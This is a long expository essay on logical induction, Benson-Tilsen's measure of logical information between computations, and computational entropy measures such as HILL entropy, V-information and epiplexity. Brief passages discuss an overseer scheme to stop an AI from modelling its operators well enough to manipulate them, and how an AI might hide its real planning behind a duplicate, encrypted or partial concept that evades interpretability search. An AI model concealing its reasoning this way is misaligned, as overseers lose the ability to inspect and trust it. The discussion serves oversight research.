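Let φ_n be the sentence "the Ack(n,n)th decimal digit of π is 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which is computable but grows extremely fast. The example needs such distant digits because a trader has enough time on day n to calculate the nth digit. Writing φ_n down is quick, but settling it takes far longer.

Suppose that a tenth of these sentences are true, that no efficient rule can pick out a subsequence with a different frequency, and that the market always prices φ_n at 5 cents on day n. A trader buys a whole share at 6 cents or less, none at 8 cents or more, and a proportional fraction in between. It limits its purchases so that it never holds more than one share in total that the deductive process has yet to settle. After 1,000 settled purchases, it has spent $50 and received about $100. A run of false sentences can lose it money, but only a limited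 amount, because the frequency of true sentences converges to a tenth. Its gains have no limit, so this market fails the criterion.

The same argument works for any recurring gap, and a trader can sell to exploit prices that are too high. P_n(φ_n) must therefore converge to 10% in a logical inductor.

The algorithm's prices move because the firm's orders have to cancel out. If this trader wants to buy at 5 cents, either the price rises or other traders in the firm sell to it. Those sellers lose about 5 cents a share on average, and their losses are capped. The buyer's gains are also limited, because the firm gains less than $1 and the other copies lose it at most $2, so a copy with weight w gains less than 3/w dollars. For the 20th trader in the list with a budget of $10, w is 2^(−30) and the limit is about $3.2 billion. If that copy gained 5 cents a share, it would need about 64 billion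 purchases to reach the limit.

A trader that reinvests its winnings would reach $3.2 billion much sooner. John Kelly showed in 1956 that the best betting strategy doubles its money at an average rate per bet equal to the relative entropy between the true frequencies and those implied by the odds. If the true frequency is 10% and the odds imply 5%, this is about 0.03 bits. A trader with the same weight could therefore turn $10 into $3.2 billion in about 950 settled bets, so the mispricing could not last longer than that. But if the deductive process has to calculate the digits, the time between settlements grows roughly as fast as the Ackermann function.

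### What the prices learn

The main theorems hold for every logical inductor over a consistent theory such as Peano arithmetic, provided the deductive process eventually rules out every world inconsistent with the theory.

For every sentence φ, a logical inductor's probability P_n(φ) converges to a limit, P_∞(φ). If the price of a share in φ kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents each time while never holding more than one share. The logical induction criterion rules out such unlimited profit at bounded risk. Convergence holds for any computable order of proofs, so a hostile teacher who presents a one-sided selection of true theorems cannot make the probability move back and forth forever.

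**Limiting coherence.** P_∞ is coherent in Gaifman's sense, as Demski's 2012 prior already was. What is new is how early the prices become reasonable.

Every logical inductor satisfies inductive coherence, the earlier requirement that P_n(φ_n) approach 1 whenever an efficient program lists the theorems φ_1, φ_2 and so on. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but arithmetic cannot prove this in general. The day-n price of "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1 as n grows, possibly long before anyone could finish running the program on that input. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. Prices also come to reflect relationships between sentences. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices eventually add up to about $3, even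 while nobody knows which three.

The theorem on **learning pseudorandom frequencies** generalizes the π example using weightings, which give each n a weight between 0 and 1, with weights that sum to infinity. An efficient program must be able to write down a continuous formula that calculates each weight from the prices so far. Suppose an efficient program lists sentences φ_1, φ_2, …, each of which the theory can prove or refute. If the weighted share of true sentences converges to p for every such weighting, then P_n(φ_n) approaches p.

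Randomness here is relative to an observer's computing power, and whether the theorem applies to π depends on an assumption about its digits. A number is normal in base 10 if every block of digits appears as often as it would in a random sequence. Yuan noted in 2016 that whether π is normal in base 10 was a wide open problem.

A harder case has sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where a distant digit of π decides whether a whole block is true or false. The overall share of true sentences may then never converge, so the theorem as stated does not apply. A stronger version, restricted to weightings that spread their weight thinly enough for earlier sentences to be settled before later ones count, shows that the prices still approach 50%. But the reasoner can look badly calibrated along the way, since it might give probability 1/2 to a million sentences in a row that all turn out to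 be true. Garrabrant and colleagues could guarantee good calibration only where the frequency of true sentences converges. Where it does not, they showed that the prices are well calibrated infinitely often, though not on every day.

### Recovering parts of Solomonoff's theory

Two further theorems connect the limiting prices to description length. Write κ(φ) for the prefix complexity of φ, the version of Kolmogorov complexity in which no program may be the beginning of another. There is a constant C > 0 such that, for every sentence φ,

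- if the theory does not refute φ, then P_∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ));
- if the theory does not prove φ, then P_∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C · 2^(−κ(φ)).

A logical inductor never becomes certain about a sentence that its axioms neither prove nor disprove. The guaranteed minimum probability is higher for simpler sentences. If one sentence takes ten more bits to describe than another, its minimum is about a thousand times lower.

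A simple trader shows why the limit cannot be 0. It starts with $1, spends 50 cents on a share when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price converged to 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for $1 in total. If the theory never refutes φ, there is always a plausible world in which every share is worth $1, so the trader's possible winnings would have no upper bound.

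The second theorem is about predicting data. Suppose the language has extra symbols b_1, b_2 and so on, with no axioms about them, which represent unknown bits. Let P_∞(σ) be the limiting probability that these bits begin with the string σ. Let M be the universal semimeasure, a form of Solomonoff's universal prior that allows for programs that stop producing output. There is a constant C > 0 such that P_∞(σ) ≥ C · M(σ) for every finite string σ. Taking logarithms shows that the total log loss of P_∞ is at most log₂(1/C) bits higher than that of M. If C were 2^(−100), the difference would be at most 100 bits over any length of data.

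The reverse inequality fails for every constant. P_∞ assigns positive probability to the set of complete and consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, while M assigns it zero, in keeping with Levin's result. This is why conditioning the universal prior on more and more axioms isn't enough to give a good predictor for mathematics. The joint probability of the axioms shrinks towards zero as more are added, and the conditional probabilities may then be ill-behaved.

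Logical induction therefore keeps Solomonoff's preference for simplicity and, in the limit, his guarantee of predicting nearly as well as any computable predictor. It also pools many weighted experts, but each of Solomonoff's experts predicts all the data, while a trader only has to find one mistake in the pooled prices. If φ costs 30 cents and "not φ" costs 50 cents, a trader can buy both and make 20 cents, whatever φ means.

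Unlike the ideal prior of Hutter and colleagues, a logical inductor does not become certain of every true general law. Over Peano arithmetic, it never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent, because arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the day-n price of "there is no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) symbols" approaches $1 as n grows.

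### Rates and computing cost

All these guarantees are asymptotic. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. For example, one could set every price to zero on each of the first trillion days, and the market would still meet the criterion. So the criterion alone doesn't guarantee good prices on any particular day.

No program can calculate in general how long to wait, either. Suppose one could calculate, for every sentence φ and every ε > 0, a day after which P_n(φ) stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. We could then decide whether any φ is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and one for an ε and a day n after the calculated day with P_n(φ) ≤ 1 − ε. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the limit of P_n(φ) is below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program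 can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, so the waiting time is uncomputable.

The algorithm's running time depends on the order in which it lists traders and tries out prices. Garrabrant and colleagues give no estimate of it, but the construction makes clear that it would be enormous. To check one list of prices, the algorithm goes through every truth assignment to the sentences that the firm might trade, or 2^300 cases for 300 sentences. The kth trader cannot start before day k, so if the traders are listed in order of program length, one with a 1,000-bit program cannot start until around day 2^1000.

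Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm's runtime as "abysmal" and say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. They compare their work to Solomonoff's theory, which is uncomputable but shares its basic method with many practical machine learning techniques: consult many experts, reward accuracy and penalise complexity. They also note that narrowing the definition of an efficient trader to linear-time traders would give a faster but less capable inductor. For a practical test, they suggest choosing a narrow area of mathematics and a set of very simple traders, then using standard approximation methods to find roughly stable prices.

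The comparison with Solomonoff is a reasonable defence of the general approach, but it doesn't make up for the lack of convergence rates. The closest equivalent to Solomonoff's bound on total log loss is the bound of 3/w dollars on each trader's gains, which applies to this particular algorithm. It limits how many profitable bets a trader can settle, but not how many days the market can stay wrong.

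In the discussion of Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield raised a different objection, that mathematicians form beliefs about a chosen conjecture, often by noticing analogies, whereas nobody can direct a logical inductor's effort towards one question. Garrabrant and colleagues list this among the problems they did not solve. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of those colleagues, replied to the point about analogies. He argued that if an efficient program can list pairs of hard sentences that usually have the same truth value, the prices in each pair will converge, except where different prices would be more accurate. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies come as neat lists of pairs. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but argued that if mathematicians can make good guesses efficiently, a trader could use the same method, and the prices would have to become at least as accurate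 as the guesses. This is a strong argument about prices in the limit, but it gives no reason to expect good prices for a particular conjecture while it is still open.

It is also hard to see why a particular price moves. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that the updating mechanism is "not very transparent" and allow that a more principled account may be possible.

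The 2016 framework is still in use. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes it in the same terms of daily prices and a slow deductive process, and presents it as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. The survey introduces it through programs that read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove within its budget that the other program will cooperate. FairBot either finds a proof or doesn't, while a logical inductor can also assign a probability between 0 and 1.

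### Evidence between statements

*Logical Induction* opens with the question of how much Yitang Zhang's proof of a bound on the gaps between primes should have raised anyone's confidence that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, though the theory does not give a number for the increase.

A logical inductor also defines conditional probabilities. The price of φ given ψ is P_n(φ and ψ)/P_n(ψ), capped at 1. The cap is needed because, early on, the market might price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, which would otherwise give a probability of 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom.

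One could therefore compare the price of φ with its price given ψ on a particular day and express the change in bits. The result would depend on the day and on the logical inductor, and two markets that both meet the criterion can disagree completely on any given day. Limiting probabilities don't solve this problem. If ψ is a theorem, its limiting probability is 1, so conditioning on it changes nothing and the information is 0 bits, as it was for Carnap and Bar-Hillel. If the theory refutes ψ, its limiting probability is 0 and the ratio is undefined. The evidence that Zhang's theorem gave mathematicians exists only at intermediate stages of reasoning, so measuring it requires choosing a particular predictor and computing budget.

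## Logical information between computations

In *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (writing as TsviBT, 2016) proposed a measure of this kind some months before he and his colleagues published *Logical Induction*. He asked how much a predictor's forecast for one computation changes when it is given the output of another. He hoped the answer would show when two programs, or two parts of programs, are doing the same work.

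The predictor, P, is an algorithm with limited computing time that assigns probabilities to the outputs of computations. Each computation comes with a stated running time and a finite list of possible outputs, so every computation halts. P can also use a knowledge base K, a list of outputs from computations that have already run. P(Y|K) is the distribution P assigns to the outputs of a computation Y given K. If another computation X outputs x, the logical information that X gives about Y is the change from P(Y|K) to P(Y|K ∪ {X=x}). Benson-Tilsen wanted P to be "good", meaning roughly that if the output of X offers a reliable way to predict Y faster or more accurately, P should use it, whatever else is in K.

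One can also average the change over every possible output of X, weighting each by its probability under P. Suppose Y is a long computation with 1,024 possible outputs, which P treats as equally likely, and X checks whether Y outputs 17. If the check succeeds, P's entropy for Y falls by 10 bits. If it fails, the entropy falls by about 0.0014 bits. The expected fall is about 0.011 bits, which is a poor estimate of the fall in either case.

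The expected change can be calculated without running X. But it averages over possible outputs of X, all but one of which are false, and P has to respond sensibly to each of them. A companion post, *Controlling the amount of logical information available to an agent*, warns that a good theory of logical uncertainty does not guarantee sensible responses. Getting them may be as hard as understanding logical counterfactuals, meaning what would follow if some mathematical fact were different. For example, given a false output for X, P might drop the assumption that X is related to Y.

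### Ways to measure the change

Benson-Tilsen suggested several measures without choosing between them, including the fall in entropy, the relative entropy between the new and old distributions, and the change in the probability of the true output. These measures can give very different results. Suppose P assigns a 90% probability to Y outputting 1, and updating on X lowers this to 10%. The entropy is 0.47 bits before and after, so the fall in entropy is zero. The relative entropy is about 2.5 bits. The logarithm of the true output's probability rises by 3.2 bits if Y outputs 0 and falls by the same amount if Y outputs 1. Only this last measure distinguishes an update towards the true output from an update away from it, and calculating it requires knowing the output of Y.

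Neuroscientists face the same choice when they measure the information between a cell's activity and one particular stimulus. *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* (Bezzi, 2018) compares four measures and finds that none has all the properties of mutual information. Relative entropy is never negative, but it isn't fully additive: the information from two observations need not equal the information from the first plus that from the second given the first. The reduction in entropy is additive but can be negative. In one of Bezzi's examples, a rat runs along a track and a brain cell fires only when the rat is in one place. If the firing rate there varies enough, the cell's response is harder to predict in that place than overall. That place then has the lowest score on the track by the entropy measure, even though it is the only place where the cell fires.

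In ordinary probability theory, both measures average to mutual information. For P, this holds only if its present forecast equals the average of the forecasts it would make after learning X, which may not be true of a predictor with limited time.

### The XOR example

Let X and Y be two difficult, unrelated computations that each output 0 or 1. P assigns probability 0.5 to each possible output and treats the two computations as independent. A third computation, Z, runs both and outputs their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of them outputs 1. P therefore also assigns probability 0.5 to Z = 1.

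Now add the fact that Y outputs 1 to the knowledge base. The output of Z then depends only on X, so P can spend on X all the time that it would have divided between X and Y. If X in fact outputs 1, then Z outputs 0, and P's probability for Z = 0 might rise to 0.8. (The figure is Benson-Tilsen's illustration, not a calculation.)

P's entropy for Z falls from 1 bit to 0.72, a reduction of 0.28 bits. The relative entropy of the new distribution with respect to the old is also 0.28 bits, because the old distribution was uniform. The log-probability of the true answer rises by log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits. This is larger because the extra work moved P towards the true answer in this case. If P is well calibrated, it will assign 0.8 to the wrong answer in one such case out of five, and the log-probability of the true answer will then fall by 1.32 bits. The average gain over many cases is therefore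 again 0.28 bits.

If X and Y are independent fair coins, Shannon's measure gives I(Y;Z) = 0, because Z is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 after Y is known. Only X, given Y, carries a full bit about Z. Benson-Tilsen counts this difference between the measures in favour of his own, since Y helps a reasoner with little time predict Z.

However, the result depends on how P divides its time between questions. Learning Y does not help P with the separate question of what X outputs, so its probability for X = 1 stays at 0.5. But once P knows that Y = 1, "X outputs 1" and "Z outputs 0" are equivalent. P gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.8, which exposes it to a Dutch book. The difference arises because Benson-Tilsen loosely assumes that P gets twice as long for a question with twice as much code. A logical inductor, the obvious candidate for P since late 2016, would eventually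 give the two sentences about the same probability.

### Which of Shannon's identities survive

Unlike Shannon mutual information, logical information is not symmetric. Under the same assumption about time, P gets half as long to predict Y as to predict Z. If P learns the output of Z and then has to predict Y, it can work on Y directly, or work on X and infer Y from X and Z, but it has too little time to do better than guess at either X or Y. So Z gives no information about Y, even though Y gives 0.28 bits about Z.

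The usable information between two computations can differ greatly by direction. Two 300-digit primes determine their product, and the product determines the primes, so if someone picks the primes at random, Shannon's measure gives nearly 2,000 bits in both directions. Multiplying the primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor the product. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define information relative to a set of permitted predictive models. They write it with an arrow from X to Y because the two directions can differ.

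For Kolmogorov complexity, the information that x contains about y is K(y) − K(y|x), and it equals the information that y contains about x up to a term that grows with the logarithm of their length. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews what happens to this symmetry under time limits. A measure due to Levin adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so a 100-bit program that runs for 2^40 steps counts as 140 bits. Ronneburger proved in 2004 that symmetry fails for this measure, and a 2026 result extends the failure to programs that use random bits. For measures that allow only polynomial time, the evidence against symmetry is strong, but a proof would settle long-standing open problems. Much of that evidence comes from one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Cryptography relies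 on them, but nobody has proved that they exist.

Goldberg and colleagues also show that a limit on time does not always have this effect. They consider programs that may guess, provided that every sequence of guesses leads the program either to produce the right string or to report failure. If such programs may also use random bits, symmetry holds on average for pairs of strings that an efficient process generates. A short program of this kind can recover the input of a one-way function from its output, by guessing the input and checking it. P has to find the input without such guesses, so this exception does not help P.

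The chain rule holds only in a weak form. With P and its time budget fixed, the entropy reductions from successive additions to K sum to the total reduction. Relative entropies do not add up this way. If one new fact moves a forecast from 50% to 90% and another moves it back, the relative entropies of the two steps total about 1.27 bits, although the forecast ends where it began. Finzi and colleagues proved that the stronger rule, that the entropy of a pair is H(X) + H(Y|X) in either order, fails for efficient predictors, assuming that one-way permutations exist. These are one-way functions that map each n-bit string to a different n-bit string. Predicting a random string and then its image under such a function takes fewer bits than predicting the image first.

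For logical information to be useful, it must violate the data-processing inequality. Running a program on outputs already in K gives an ideal reasoner no new information, but it can give P a great deal. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a model that reads ordinary language can predict almost nothing from an encrypted message until someone decrypts it.

In their theory, information is never negative, because the permitted models always include some that ignore the extra data, and the measure uses whichever model does best on average. Benson-Tilsen's P is a single algorithm applied to a single question, so a true fact can lower the probability it assigns to the right answer, much as a one-sided selection of theorems misled the reasoners that condition on proofs.

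### Three intended uses

One use was to limit what an AI system can model. People might want a system that can invent a cure for cancer but cannot predict its operators well enough to talk them into accepting a fake one. Withholding data about the operators may not be enough, since a powerful system could infer a lot from very little, so the companion post also considers limiting logical information. Let H be a computation that stands in for a person's responses. When the agent asks to run a computation X, an overseer allows it only if adding the output to K would not make P's forecast of H much more precise. If P predicts at least as well as the agent, the agent cannot predict anything about H from K that P cannot. The post concludes that the scheme fails. One seemingly decisive reason is that finding a design people would approve already involves learning something about what they approve.

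The second use was to match parts of different world models. The universal prior's hypotheses are programs that take in observations and output predictions, and nothing marks which part of a program, if any, represents the chairs that an agent might care about. Benson-Tilsen suggests that two parts correspond if they are logically informative about each other. For example, a particle simulation of a room and a wire-frame model of a chair in that room are both fully specified and deterministic, so the Shannon mutual information between them is zero. But if P lacks the time to run either one, learning what the wire-frame chair does when someone tips it by 60 degrees lets P better predict what the corresponding particles will do.

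This might also help with ontological crises. An agent that replaces classical physics with quantum mechanics could look for the parts of its new model that are most informative about the things it valued in the old one. A happy person would be made of different stuff in the two models, but the computations would be very similar. Even more tentatively, Benson-Tilsen thought one could ask how much matching parts across many hypotheses influenced an AI system's decision.

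A predictor under logical uncertainty tries only to get most programs mostly right. Rice's theorem leaves open whether an algorithm could do this, since it rules out only algorithms that decide, for every program, whether its outputs have a given (nontrivial) property. Defining a "part" was harder. Benson-Tilsen tried treating each hypothesis as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update by a fixed rule, and calling any easily computed subset of the bits in its history a part. He presented this as a definition that he thought did not work, and he doubted that programs divide neatly into parts with separate functions. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* approaches a similar problem by starting with correlated outputs of a model and looking for the reason they are correlated. Later work on latent variables and condensation puts conditions on the concepts themselves.

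The third use was to stop an AI system from creating conscious beings inside its own calculations, where they might suffer. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Nonperson predicate*, describes a test that returns either "Don't know" or "Definitely not a person" and must never return the second result for a person. In Benson-Tilsen's version, an overseer instead keeps a reference simulation of a human and vetoes any computation that is logically informative about it. This blocks computations that resemble that human and allows all others, including minds that are quite unlike ours. To find out whether a computation resembles a person, P might also have to do much of the computation itself, and so cause the harm the veto was meant to prevent.

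### Problems that a better predictor might solve

Different predictors can give different values for how informative X is, because they use its output differently. Benson-Tilsen compares this to the choice of programming language in Solomonoff's theory, and hopes that the choice of predictor would also stop mattering in large enough cases. The comparison makes his proposal look stronger than it is, because a theorem limits the difference between two programming languages, but no theorem does so for two bounded predictors. A better theory of logical uncertainty could close this gap by showing that all good predictors roughly agree.

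Such a theory might also handle false outputs in the expected change. *Open problem*, a post on "thin logical priors", poses the problem of finding a computable prior over logical facts that would support reasonable counterfactuals. The expected change requires something close to this.

Observations of the physical world cause a milder difficulty. A picture from a camera pointed at a computer running Y may reveal Y's output, and a limit on logical information alone would miss this leak. P could treat each observation as another statement, about the state of a sensor, and measure total information instead.

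### Problems that would remain

The method detects a connection between X and Y only when the predictor P is uncertain about Y's output, so a better predictor can miss more connections. If P can compute Y, it assigns probability 1 to the true output before and after learning X, and nothing it learns is informative about Y. Such a P can't show whether Y contains a particular conscious computation.

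The XOR example shows how sensitive the measure is. Suppose P guesses X or Y correctly with probability 50% after spending one unit of time on it, 80% after two, and 100% after four. Before learning Y, P splits its time evenly between X and Y. With four units in total, for example, it has an 80% chance of being right about each. It gets Z right if it is right about both or wrong about both, so its chance of getting Z right is 68%.

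| Time allowed for Z | Probability of the true Z before learning Y | After learning Y | Entropy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 2 units | 50% | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 4 units | 68% | 100% | 0.90 bits |
| 8 units | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |

The relation between Y and Z is the same in every row. A reading of zero can mean that P has too little time to use the relation, or so much time that it doesn't need it. One could report the whole curve instead of a single number, but that would require running P at many time budgets for every pair of computations.

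The budget also can't be held at a useful level, because P needs time to read K, and K grows. If Y takes a million steps to run and K has reached a million entries, a P with enough time to read K also has enough time to run Y. The companion post adds that facts that were uninformative when they entered K may become informative once P has more time to work with them. So an overseer can't approve a computation once and for all. Benson-Tilsen says a clever way of preprocessing K might avoid the problem, but he doesn't have one.

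The chair example has a related difficulty. Pointing to a chair inside a large physical model requires a program that picks out the right bits of the model's history, and that program may be long. P must analyse it to recognise that the bits describe a chair. In most cases P would need less computation to answer the question about the chair directly, and then the pointer contributes nothing. There are also very many candidates to search, since a history of only 100 bits has about 10^30 subsets.

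Another problem is that a pointer, a program meant to pick out part of a model, could instead compute Y itself, then select a 1 from the model's history if Y outputs 1 and a 0 if it doesn't. Any long history contains plenty of both. Benson-Tilsen's remedy is to add only the values of particular bits to K, not the result of the program that chose them. This works only if P ignores the fact that somebody chose those bits. A good predictor probably should not ignore that, any more than it should ignore how a teacher selects theorems. A better P would therefore be easier to inform through the choice of bits.

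The method does not capture some of what people care about. A player who wins a video game may care that the victory screen would not have appeared without their effort, which depends on what the game would have done in other circumstances. Even a perfect matching method would only find structures that correspond to each other. Someone would still have to write down computations that exemplify what people value, which Benson-Tilsen says "seems like most of the problem".

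### The author's verdict and a later return

Benson-Tilsen opened his post by saying that the idea does not work as stated and that this kind of problem "should probably be sidestepped anyway". He thought it might be better to build a reasoning system whose parts have clear meanings from the start, or to have AI systems learn human-like goals and world models directly without matching up their parts.

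That seems right about the uses, since each needs a number that stays meaningful as P improves and K grows, and this one doesn't. The definition works better as a description of what one particular reasoner learned on one occasion, such as how Zhang's theorem affected a mathematician's confidence in the twin prime conjecture.

He returned to the idea briefly in *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* (2022). To find out whether an AI system is planning something that involves a coffee cup, someone might look for its concept of a coffee cup and watch when the system uses it. But the system may have a second concept that serves some of the same purposes. For example, it could calculate how to move an object of a certain shape and density without connecting the result to the idea of coffee. The post suggests that one might find such duplicates by searching for anything with "high mutual logical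 information" with the known concept.

The search might expose a crude deception, in which a system uses one concept to display harmless thoughts and an exact copy of it to do its real planning. According to the post, the search would probably have much more trouble with a copy that is partial, encrypted, spread thinly through other skills, or rebuilt from simpler pieces whenever the system needs it. An encrypted copy would be hard to find because, as Xu and colleagues argue for encrypted messages, a predictor that cannot decrypt it can extract almost no information from it.

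## Entropy relative to a computing budget

The value of Benson-Tilsen's logical information depends on the choice of predictor. Cryptographers had avoided a similar problem decades earlier by considering every algorithm within a given computing budget. Their standard example is the pseudorandom generator.

### A 128-bit seed

Suppose a generator G stretches a random 128-bit seed to 1,024 bits. There are only 2^128 seeds, so the output's Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits, and at most one 1,024-bit string in 2^896 can appear. With unlimited time, an observer could try every seed and recognise an output almost without error. G is secure if every efficient test accepts its outputs with the same probability as truly random strings, to within some tiny ε. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this is equivalent to no efficient algorithm being able to predict the next bit of the output noticeably better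 than guessing.

The fixed sizes here are only an illustration. The formal definition lets the seed's length grow, "efficient" means polynomial in that length, and ε must shrink faster than 1 over any polynomial in it. Secure generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

Yao used compression to measure how many bits the output contains for an efficient observer. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) describes his definition as Shannon's with the added condition that encoding and decoding must both be efficient. The 128-bit seed fully describes the output, and a decoder only has to run G on it. But an encoder would have to recover the seed from the output, which takes too long, so Yao's entropy for the output is about 1,024 bits.

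Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby instead compared a distribution with others that look like it. Their measure, HILL entropy, uses min-entropy. A distribution has k bits of min-entropy if its most likely outcome has probability 2^(−k). In the notation of *Condensed Unpredictability* (2015), X has HILL entropy of at least k if there is some Y with at least k bits of min-entropy that no test of size s can tell from X with an advantage above ε. For the generator, Y can be the uniform distribution on 1,024-bit strings, so the HILL entropy is 1,024 bits. This figure can fall as the tests get stronger, and a test with time to try every seed would bring it down to at most about 128 bits.

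High HILL entropy implies high Yao entropy, because an efficient compressor can also be used as a test that compresses a string, decompresses it, and checks whether it comes back from fewer bits. The converse can fail, since a test may detect a flaw that no efficient encoder can exploit. Cryptographers tend to prefer HILL entropy, partly because it is easy to use. *A Convex Analysis Approach to Computational Entropy* (2013) notes that applying a randomness extractor, a standard purifying step, to a source with high HILL entropy yields pseudorandom bits.

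Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity gives a very different answer. K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. This limits the time for running the program but not the time for finding it. For an output of G, the generator together with the seed is such a program, so K^t is at most 128 bits plus the length of G. *The program is still there* (2026) uses generators that square the length of their seeds to show how much shorter the shortest fast program can be than any an efficient algorithm is likely to find. A 128-bit seed then yields 16,384 bits, and every output has a fast program of roughly 128 bits. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding a fast program of even 8,192 bits.

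Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard" means that for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong with probability at least 1/p(n) on random n-bit strings, once n is large enough (*Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints*, 2026).

### Predictors from a chosen family

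Machine learning researchers need a measure that they can estimate from data. Xu and colleagues start with a family V of permitted models. Each model f takes an input x, or no input at all (written ∅), and returns a probability distribution over Y. The V-entropy is the lowest average log loss that any model in the family achieves:

- H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[log 1/f[x](y)];
- H_V(Y) = min over f in V of E[log 1/f[∅](y)].

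The usable information from X to Y is I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X). If V contains every possible model, this is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear models with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, it is proportional to the variance that a linear regression explains, so R² is usable information, rescaled.

Computation can increase usable information. Let Y be the XOR of two fair coin flips, and let V contain only models that look at one of the two. Neither flip alone helps predict Y, so the usable information is 0 bits, while Shannon's measure gives 1 bit. If someone calculates the XOR in advance and replaces the first flip with it, the same models can use the full bit. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the calculation makes existing information more usable without creating any.

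The generator is a more extreme case. If V contains all efficient predictors, the output has a V-entropy of about 1,024 bits, which drops to 0 once the predictor has the seed. The 128-bit seed therefore provides about 1,024 bits of usable information, far more than its own entropy.

Restricting the family also makes estimation easier. Shannon information is hard to estimate when the data have many dimensions, but Xu and colleagues proved that if V is not too rich, the error in an estimate from N samples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as much data halves the error.

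### Structure and randomness under a time limit

These entropies measure what an observer cannot predict. In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues added a measure of what it can learn, by putting a time limit on the two-part code. They consider programs P that can, within T(n) steps, both draw a sample from a distribution over n-bit strings and calculate the probability of any given string. Let P* be the program that minimises

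|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The first term at the minimum is the epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|, which measures structure. The second is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)], which measures the remaining randomness. X usually stands for a whole dataset.

For n random bits, the structure S_T is a small constant and the randomness H_T is about n. For a string that is equally likely to be 0101… or 1010…, both are small. Finzi and colleagues proved that for the n-bit output of a secure generator, under any polynomial time limit, H_T is at least n − 2 − nε and S_T is at most a constant plus nε. The output of G therefore has at least about 1,022 bits of randomness and almost no structure.

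The proof uses a good model as a test to distinguish G's outputs from random strings. Since probabilities add up to 1, the model can give at most 2^(1024−t) strings a probability of 2^(−(1024−t)) or more. A random string is one of them with probability at most 2^(−t). A program can quickly check whether a string is one of them by running the model, so an output of G is one of them with probability at most 2^(−t) + ε. Adding up over all t shows that the model saves at most about 1 + 1,024ε bits on average.

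Running G therefore raises the time-bounded entropy by nearly 900 bits. A transformation cannot have this effect if a short, fast program reverses it, because an observer could run that program and then use its model of the original data. Finzi and colleagues conclude that processes for generating synthetic training data should be hard to undo if they are to produce new information.

The theorem about structure is much weaker. If one-way functions exist, then for some distributions over n-bit strings, epiplexity grows at least as fast as log n. The proof uses a pseudorandom function with an m-bit secret key. A model that stores the key predicts the data well, and a counting argument shows that for some keys every program shorter than log m bits does worse. For a 1,000-bit key, this guarantees only about 10 bits of structure, and the evidence for large values of epiplexity comes only from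 experiments.

The chain rule fails for one-way permutations, and this affects any model that can predict a string and its image in either order. If the model fits the easy order, it must assign some pairs different joint probabilities in the two orders, which violates Bayes' theorem.

### Estimating epiplexity

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. The number of bits needed to store a network's weights directly would greatly overstate how much it has learned, so they instead count the bits needed to describe the training run that produced it.

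The simpler estimate, called prequential, is the area under the training loss curve above the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 4 bits to 3 bits per token over a million tokens, the estimate is 500,000 bits. The estimate is almost zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for simple data, because the loss falls at once. The argument for this estimate relies on the symmetry of information, which fails under time limits, so the estimate is only a heuristic.

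The stricter method trains a "student" network on samples from a "teacher". Someone who has the student can reconstruct each sample from a message whose length is about the relative entropy between the two networks' predictions. *Requential Coding* (2026) describes the scheme in detail. The student proposes batches of data and the code records which one the teacher accepts, so the total length does not depend on the number of parameters or the entropy of the data. The stricter method takes 2 to 10 times as long to run as the simple estimate. The simple estimate usually gives a value several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

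### What the experiments found

The cleanest experiments use cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that update by a fixed rule. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, had to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps, over 100 million tokens of output. Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern, and the networks soon predicted it perfectly, so both measures were low. Under rule 30 the loss did not fall at all, so measured randomness was maximal and no structure was found. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and the epiplexity was high. The programs that generate the three datasets have nearly the same length and running time.

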